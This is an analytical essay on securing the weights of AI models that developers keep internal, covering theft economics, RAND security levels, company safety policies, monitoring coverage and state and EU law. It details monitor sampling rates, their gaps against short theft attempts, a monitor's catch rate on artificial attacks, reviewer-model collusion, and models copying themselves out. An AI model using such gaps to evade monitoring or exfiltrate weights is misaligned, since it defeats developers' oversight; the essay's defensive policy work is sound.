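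The clearest effect of withholding a model is that it becomes more valuable to thieves. The forum whose members used Mythos Preview was devoted to gathering information about unreleased models, so the restriction was part of the attraction. Those members apparently wanted to try the model, not steal it. But Anthropic undertook its April security effort partly because Mythos had become a plausible target for well-resourced attackers. It based that conclusion on the model's abilities, however, and would have had to worry about the same attackers after a release.

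A model may go without safeguards for longer if it stays internal. A developer has to build and test classifiers for a model before selling it, and can then use them on internal traffic too. A developer with no plans to release the model has less reason to do that work, though it can decide to pay for it at any time.

More capable models tend to get more privileged access, and capability affects this more than whether the model is withheld. Withholding matters mainly when the internal model is much more capable than any model on sale, because the developer then gives its most sensitive work to a model that few people have tested.

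Anthropic reviews models before internal use. According to Mowshowitz, it first allowed Model 2 in settings with better controls, then more widely. The review was much shorter than the one before a public release, and it relied mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier checkpoints. When a model later goes on sale, full testing and customers' discoveries soon fill in the gaps, but this may never happen for Model 2.

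A simple calculation shows when these enlarged exposures would outweigh the benefit of keeping weights off public serving machines. Let *i* be the yearly chance that someone steals a released model through internal systems, and *s* the additional chance of theft from serving machines. Suppose withholding multiplies the internal chance by *a*, because thieves try harder, and the harm from a theft by *h*, because the thief gets something unavailable elsewhere. Withholding reduces the expected harm from theft if:

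a × h < (i + s) ÷ i

If *i* is 2% and *s* is 3%, which are invented figures, the right-hand side is 2.5. If withholding makes a theft 1.5 times as likely through internal systems and 1.5 times as harmful, the left-hand side is 2.25, and withholding still helps slightly. If both factors are 2, the left-hand side is 4, and withholding makes matters worse. Nobody has published reliable values for any of these four quantities, but they are what a developer would need to argue about. The formula also implies that a company with weak internal security gains least from withholding, because when *i* is large compared with *s*, most thefts would happen through internal systems even if the model were served.

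### What a release would change

Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility also covers training and its own use of models. It said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. The incidents of 2026 support this view. Unreleased models attacked outside systems, contractors used a restricted model without its biological safeguards, and privileged agents caused damage on a sensitive cluster.

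This is an argument for better internal security, but not necessarily for releasing the model. A release would not remove the access that staff accounts, research clusters and privileged agents already have, and it would add misuse by a very large number of people. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described malicious uses of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, all involving the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which anyone could buy. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

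That result is encouraging about safeguards and access restrictions, but it doesn't show the separate effect of each. Mythos had few users, while Fable was open to everyone behind broad classifiers. Fable had been on sale for only the last twelve weeks of the nine-month period, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected. A developer considering a release would have to expect some misuse and judge how much its filters could prevent.

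Releasing the model would bring more outside scrutiny, but a developer can get some without releasing it. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in February and March and found several weaknesses, some of which the company had fixed by August. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

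## Setting and checking the protection of internal weights

A developer that keeps its strongest model internal must still decide how well to protect the weights, and a regulator, auditor or board member may have to judge that decision. They can all follow the same procedure: list the internal models, rate each one, choose a security level for it, and check whether the controls meet that level. The state laws that cover internal models set no minimum level, so developers mostly choose their own.

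### List the internal models

An inventory has to include the models a company built only for its own use and the internal versions of models it sells. attacksurfaceai cites Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report as a public example. Anthropic sorted its models into eight categories and described where each ran, what people used it for, how capable it was and what the company knew about its behavior. One category covered internal models, which produced training data, scored answers for reinforcement learning or were used for research. None was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best public model.

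That inventory helps a reader judge how the models might behave, but it is too coarse for protecting weights. Anthropic grouped models by name, so it seems to have counted a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals as Opus 4.6. The list also went out of date almost at once, because Anthropic began using an early version of the much stronger Mythos Preview on February 24, the day the policy behind the report took effect.

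To protect the weights, a developer needs a record of each version that shows:

- which model it came from and what changed
- where every stored or running copy is, and who operates the machine
- which people and automated accounts can read the weights
- which tools and permissions the model has
- when someone will delete it or review the need for it

Delaney and colleagues recommend separate counts of the employees and contractors who can send the model requests, fine-tune it, or read its weights. Their recommendation also covers the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a list of models in current use would omit.

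### Rate each model

attacksurfaceai proposes an automated first check of every internal model, followed by full testing of those that might be dangerous. The reviewer asks what the model can do, which systems it can reach and how it differs from the model it came from. The reviewer also considers what could happen if someone stole it, if an attacker took control of it, or if it acted against the company. A company may use AI for this check, but the reviewing model could collude with the model under review.

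attacksurfaceai distinguishes a model's actual risk, with its present safeguards and access, from its potential risk if someone changed them. Potential risk is the better guide to protecting weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards. Actual risk matters more for deciding who may use the model and what the model may do. The two ratings can differ a lot, as these invented examples show:

| Internal model | Capability | Safeguards | Privileges | Protection against theft | Limits on use |
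|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest teacher | Ahead of every public model | Some filters off | Can start training jobs | Strongest | Strict |
| Helpful-only version of that teacher | The same | No refusals | Test machines only | Strongest | Strict, with few users |
| Helpful-only version of an old model | Below free downloadable models | No refusals | Test machines only | Ordinary | Moderate |
| Small code reviewer | Low | Normal | Can approve changes to production code | Ordinary | Strict |

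The small code-review model would be worth little to a thief, but an attacker who altered its weights could get malicious code approved, so the weights need strong protection against tampering.

The developer has to repeat the rating as models change. Delaney and colleagues propose a review when a system becomes riskier than anything the developer has released. It could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes its goals harder to check. Adding one tool would not normally trigger a review, but many small changes can add up, so they also propose a review every three months.

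### RAND's five levels

RAND divides attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It defines each security level by the tier it should stop, so SL1 should stop OC1 attacks, SL2 should stop OC2 attacks, and so on.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Approximate resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
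| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking organizations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

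The boundaries between security levels are matters of judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, and averaged their estimates of which attackers could carry out each kind of attack, though the experts sometimes disagreed strongly. RAND treats the levels as points on a continuum, and a developer may have SL4 protection against malicious software but SL2 against a bribed employee. A thief will look for the weakest protection, so a single overall level should reflect it.

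A developer can choose a security level by asking who would gain enough from stealing the weights to pay for the attack. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, nearly eight times the budget of an OC4 attack. A state that wanted such a model could therefore save money by stealing it, even before counting the value of a lead over its rivals, so SL4 is a reasonable target for a leading internal model. A student model that is no better than models anyone can download needs far less protection, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of weights that are already public.

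RAND advises gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people who may read them. If each authorized person had a 0.1% chance per year of trying to steal the weights, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be 63% with 1,000 people and about 5% with 50. The real rate is unknown, and this calculation assumes that people act independently, which isn't true of those who share a recruiter or a grievance. But the company can reduce the number of authorized people more easily than it can judge everyone's loyalty.

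RAND's SL3 measures therefore include copy-resistant interfaces, which let people use a model without being able to read its weights.

### Differential security

In a 2026 proposal called differential security, attacksurfaceai argues that a company should give stronger protection to any internal model that poses more risk than its leading public model. The minimum would be protection against OC4 attackers, or roughly SL4. Companies would write this into their safety policies and apply it by default, without waiting for proof that a particular model is dangerous.

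The proposal would require a large improvement in security. attacksurfaceai estimates that leading developers are at about SL3, which would leave them open to state attackers. The estimate is one analyst's reading of public evidence, and no published audit supports it. Some controls are closer to SL4, such as Anthropic's rule that employee devices may run only approved software. Others fall short. For example, Anthropic limits outgoing data through network settings, while SL4 calls for limits in the hardware.

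Applying SL4 only to the riskiest models costs less than applying it everywhere, and the company can learn from the attempt before extending it. But the riskiest models are often the ones that researchers use most. Suppose 300 researchers each make two requests a day to work with weights, and each request delays their work by 15 minutes while they wait for a second person's approval. The company loses 150 working hours a day, which is about what 19 full-time researchers work. Researchers who can do more of their work through a copy-resistant interface will need fewer approvals.

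A company that banned large transfers out of its research cluster would also have to train each model at one site. attacksurfaceai warns that proposals that ignore these drawbacks will lead to more inertia, and suggests asking staff how new controls would affect their work. The proposal doesn't estimate how much SL4 would slow research, which is probably what a company would most want to know before agreeing to it.

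Comparing an internal model with the company's best public model also creates an odd incentive. Once the company releases its strongest model with normal safeguards, that model no longer exceeds the best public model and might lose its stronger protection. But its weights are then on more machines, and a thief would gain nearly as much from them as before. Tying the security level to the model's own capability would avoid this problem, and the company could lower the level when open models catch up.

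### What developers' own policies require

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cover internal models to some degree, but they differ in when the duties begin.

| Developer and policy | Before public release | During internal use | Security for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Adequate safeguards for models at High or Critical capability | Safeguards during development for models at Critical capability | Stronger controls at High and Critical; no RAND level named |
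| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) | A system card for each new model | Regular risk reports that include internal models | Protection of the more capable models against most non-state attackers |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) | A safety case for models that reach a critical capability level | A safety case for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Recommended levels based on RAND's, up to SL4 |

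A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

OpenAI's rule is the clearest on models that nobody outside the company will use. It requires extra safeguards for models that have reached Critical capability, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed." OpenAI must also halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, so the rule could now apply to an actual model.

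attacksurfaceai sees two gaps in it. OpenAI might never test some internal versions for Critical capability, and a model just below the threshold could still be riskier than anything on sale. The framework is also vague about which extra security measures an internal model would get.

Of the three policies, only Google DeepMind's uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels, which makes it easier to check. But its recommendations are for the whole industry, and a reader still has to find out whether Google meets them.

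Anthropic's policy has changed the most. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the changelog lists five versions between February 24 and July 8, so anyone checking compliance should note which version applied on the day in question.

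Mowshowitz expects developers to change or work around a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but hasn't crossed it. If he is right, these policies are better evidence of a company's concerns than of its future actions.

### Anthropic's ten controls

The February report lists ten controls on model weights. Some date back to at least May 2025, when Anthropic described limits on outgoing data and two-person approval in its account of stronger safeguards.

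| Control | What it does | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the transfer of large files | Theft over the network |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve access | A lone insider or one stolen account |
| Approved software only | Blocks other programs on employee devices | Malicious software |
| Hardware security keys | Tie logins to a physical key and the real website | Fake login pages |
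| Approved devices only | Stop other computers from logging in to systems with weights | Stolen passwords |
| Storage restrictions | Stop anyone from writing weights to outside cloud storage | Careless or dishonest copying |
| Hourly logins | Make privileged cloud users prove their identity again | Stolen sessions |
| Network separation | Isolates more sensitive systems | Intruders who enter elsewhere |
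| Central monitoring | Collects records and flags unusual activity | Slow or unfamiliar attacks |
| Location checks | Reject privileged requests from unapproved networks | Stolen credentials used from outside |

Most of these controls stop an outsider who steals a password or gets malware onto an employee's laptop, but fewer would stop a trusted employee working from an approved device and location. Two-person approval helps against such an employee, unless the second person approves requests out of habit.

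Anthropic designed its security program to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. The program excludes three groups: state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That covers nearly everyone who could copy the weights as part of their job, so Anthropic doesn't claim to stop such an employee. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so the estimate that developers are near SL3 looks generous to Anthropic on this point.

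*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't identify the six. It acknowledged that it still couldn't stop the excluded attackers and said that no other leading developer could either. It expects protecting the weights to get harder as it adds computing from suppliers whose security varies, and as attackers improve faster than defenses. A company can greatly improve a control without renaming it, so outsiders can't tell from the unchanged list whether security has improved or by how much.

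### How much the monitoring covers

Controls on people don't necessarily stop an agent that already has permission to act, so Anthropic also uses AI models to review records of what its internal agents do. The August report gives the share of traffic that one such monitor, which sees both the request and the response, examines:

| Internal traffic | Share examined |
|---|---|
| Important actions by common coding agents | 25% |
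| Other traffic in which the model uses tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

A second monitor, which receives only the model's side, reads all the visible reasoning from common agent tools. After software filters out false alarms, researchers examine about 50 cases a week.

All the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in traffic that the first monitor sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picks actions at random, it has an 18% chance of examining at least one of 100 harmful actions and an 86% chance of examining at least one of 1,000. At a 25% sampling rate, it would have a 94% chance of examining at least one of ten. One sampled request may also reveal earlier steps, because it can include the conversation so far. Copying a file of weights might take only a few actions, so low sampling rates are better for detecting long campaigns of misuse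 than for detecting theft.

The monitor also has to recognize attacks in the activity it checks. In a pilot test for the February report, an earlier monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks that researchers had designed to be subtle, and it did better on simpler ones. All these attacks were artificial or edited, so a capable model trying to avoid detection might evade the monitor more often.

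### What the laws require

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act and a proposed federal law. The four differ most in what makes an internal model subject to them.

| Law | What brings an internal model under it | What the developer must report | Who receives it | Main exemption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
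| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations, if the company has over $500 million in revenue; "extensive" internal use triggers a review | A safety framework and a summary of risks from internal use every three months | The public gets the framework; the state Office of Emergency Services gets the summary | Full transparency reports cover only models available to third parties |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | The same, plus registration of the developer | The public gets the framework; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets the rest | Models that the company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York |
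| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, use of the model in a system that the company puts into service in the EU for itself | A safety framework, serious incidents and, once the law treats the model as on the market, a detailed model report | The European AI Office | Systems built and used solely for scientific research |

SB 53, which has the most direct provision on weights, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws set no minimum standard for a company's plan. The company has to describe what it does and then do it, so a developer that promised and delivered SL2 could comply.

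Incident reports are another source of information. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition in June, under which the theft itself would count. This would suit weights better, since the harm may come months after the theft.

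The EU's position is less certain. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, which doesn't obviously include internal use. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models in regular use, though no court has tested this reading. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but says the relevant duties should always apply to the most capable models, those with systemic risk.

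Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also agree to protect against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves out. This partly conflicts with Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders, though a company can work to reduce a risk without claiming to stop it. Kwon and Casper argue that the research exemption covers work such as building deliberately faulty models for safety studies, and shouldn't cover a model that helps build commercial products.

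Illinois has gone further on verification. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits could show whether a company applies the controls it describes. How much they help with internal models will depend on whether auditors can examine the systems that hold those models.

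### Gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in the laws they compare. Key terms are unclear, fixed reporting dates don't suit models that change continuously, and regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist.

Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. It could depend on the number of users, the amount of computing or how much the company relies on the model. The start of extensive use can also be harder to date than a release, because a model can go from a few experiments to daily use without anyone making a formal decision.

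The timing problem arises even when a company reports on schedule. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and adds tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company itself decides whether any one change was large enough to report. The regulator then gets a summary without the underlying test results.

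The lack of information also weakens regulators' powers. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first need to know that the company had a powerful model. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model kept inside the company. Officials will learn from New York's registration rule which developers to ask, but not which models those developers have.

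### What developers could disclose

Two papers from April 2026 try to make internal reports more informative. In one, Delaney and colleagues want developers to argue that each new internal model is safe enough by addressing whether the model or an insider would have the ability, motive and opportunity to cause harm. They expect arguments based on lack of ability to weaken as models improve. They say developers should update a report within 14 days when new evidence undermines one of its arguments. Developers should also give regulators the details of defenses against insiders in a confidential annex, because those details could help a thief.

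*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Its full list covers capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, but it asks companies to start with four items:

- which worrying behaviors they monitor and how they would respond
- how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
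- what safety measures they apply to internal models
- how much of the code for training new models a human expert reviews

None of these items directly covers who can read the weights or how many copies exist. The full list includes the approximate number of employees with access to internal models, but "access" could mean only permission to send requests. Delaney and colleagues' separate count of people who can read weights is more useful for judging the risk of theft.

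Both papers rely on developers to tell the truth. The second paper concedes that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but argues that companies have weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. A company that has never tested its controls could also give a false account without knowing it.

### Checking the controls

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outside check can add. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed, partly based on its own tests of the model, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The review didn't cover the security of weights, but a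 similar one could.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an assessment, so a developer can no longer easily argue that such access is impractical.

Companies also publish goals that outsiders can follow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is partly redacted, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company finished one goal, on internal testing of its defenses against misuse, on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged the goal complete, and the goal concerned misuse, so its completion is little evidence of how secure the weights are.

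An auditor with access can test the controls directly:

| Developer's claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The inventory is complete | Search storage and running jobs for large weight files that are not on the list |
| Few people can read the weights | Compare the staff list with the permissions on the storage systems, including automated accounts |
| Nobody can get access alone | Ask an authorized employee to try without a second approval |
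| Outgoing data is limited | Try to send out a harmless file as large as the compressed weights |
| Staff would notice a theft | Repeat the transfer slowly, without warning the security team |
| Deleted models are gone | Look for them in backups and at each cloud supplier |

The auditor should choose which systems to test and when, because a company can prepare one cluster for inspection and leave the others as they were. The public report can give the result of each test without explaining how to defeat the control.

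### Proposals that are not yet law

As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate leading AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, a requirement that would not apply to a model kept permanently internal. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about such a model even if the company had not announced it.

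*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that a developer with a much stronger new model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it internally to help build the next one. That wait could be as long as the current lead of internal models over those on sale. It would give evaluators time to test the model before it received wide permissions. It would not protect the weights, so the developer would still need the full security level in place before training ended.

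### Which duties would apply to a model like Model 2?

These are the main rules that could apply to Model 2, which Anthropic uses heavily but, according to Axios, had no plans to release:

| Rule | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | Yes. The company included Model 2 in its August risk report. |
| California SB 53 | Only if training took more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic would then have to cover the model in its summaries of internal risk, but would owe no transparency report. |
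| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027, under the same condition, if Anthropic still has the model and develops or operates it at least partly in New York |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if Anthropic uses it in the EU as part of a working system |
| Differential security, if Anthropic adopted it | Yes in July 2026. By December, only if weaker safeguards or wider permissions made it riskier than the public models |

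The compute threshold could matter most. Most Claude models released in 2026 were below it, and Anthropic hasn't published how much compute it used to train Model 2. If Model 2 was also below the threshold, neither state law would treat it as a frontier model, even though it was more capable than anything Anthropic sold at the time. The EU presumes systemic risk at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, so its rules would be more likely to cover the model.

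If SB 53 applies, Anthropic could hardly deny that it uses Model 2 extensively. It would have to review its risk assessments and safeguards as part of deciding to use the model that way. Letting contractors try the model would not necessarily count as a release, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

The last row of the table follows from the pace of progress. Fable 5.2, on sale since September, probably outscores Model 2 on Anthropic's capability index. A rule based only on capability would have required SL4 for Model 2 for a few months, probably less time than a company would need to build SL4 protections. A developer that wants SL4 for its strongest internal model therefore has to build them for whichever model comes next.
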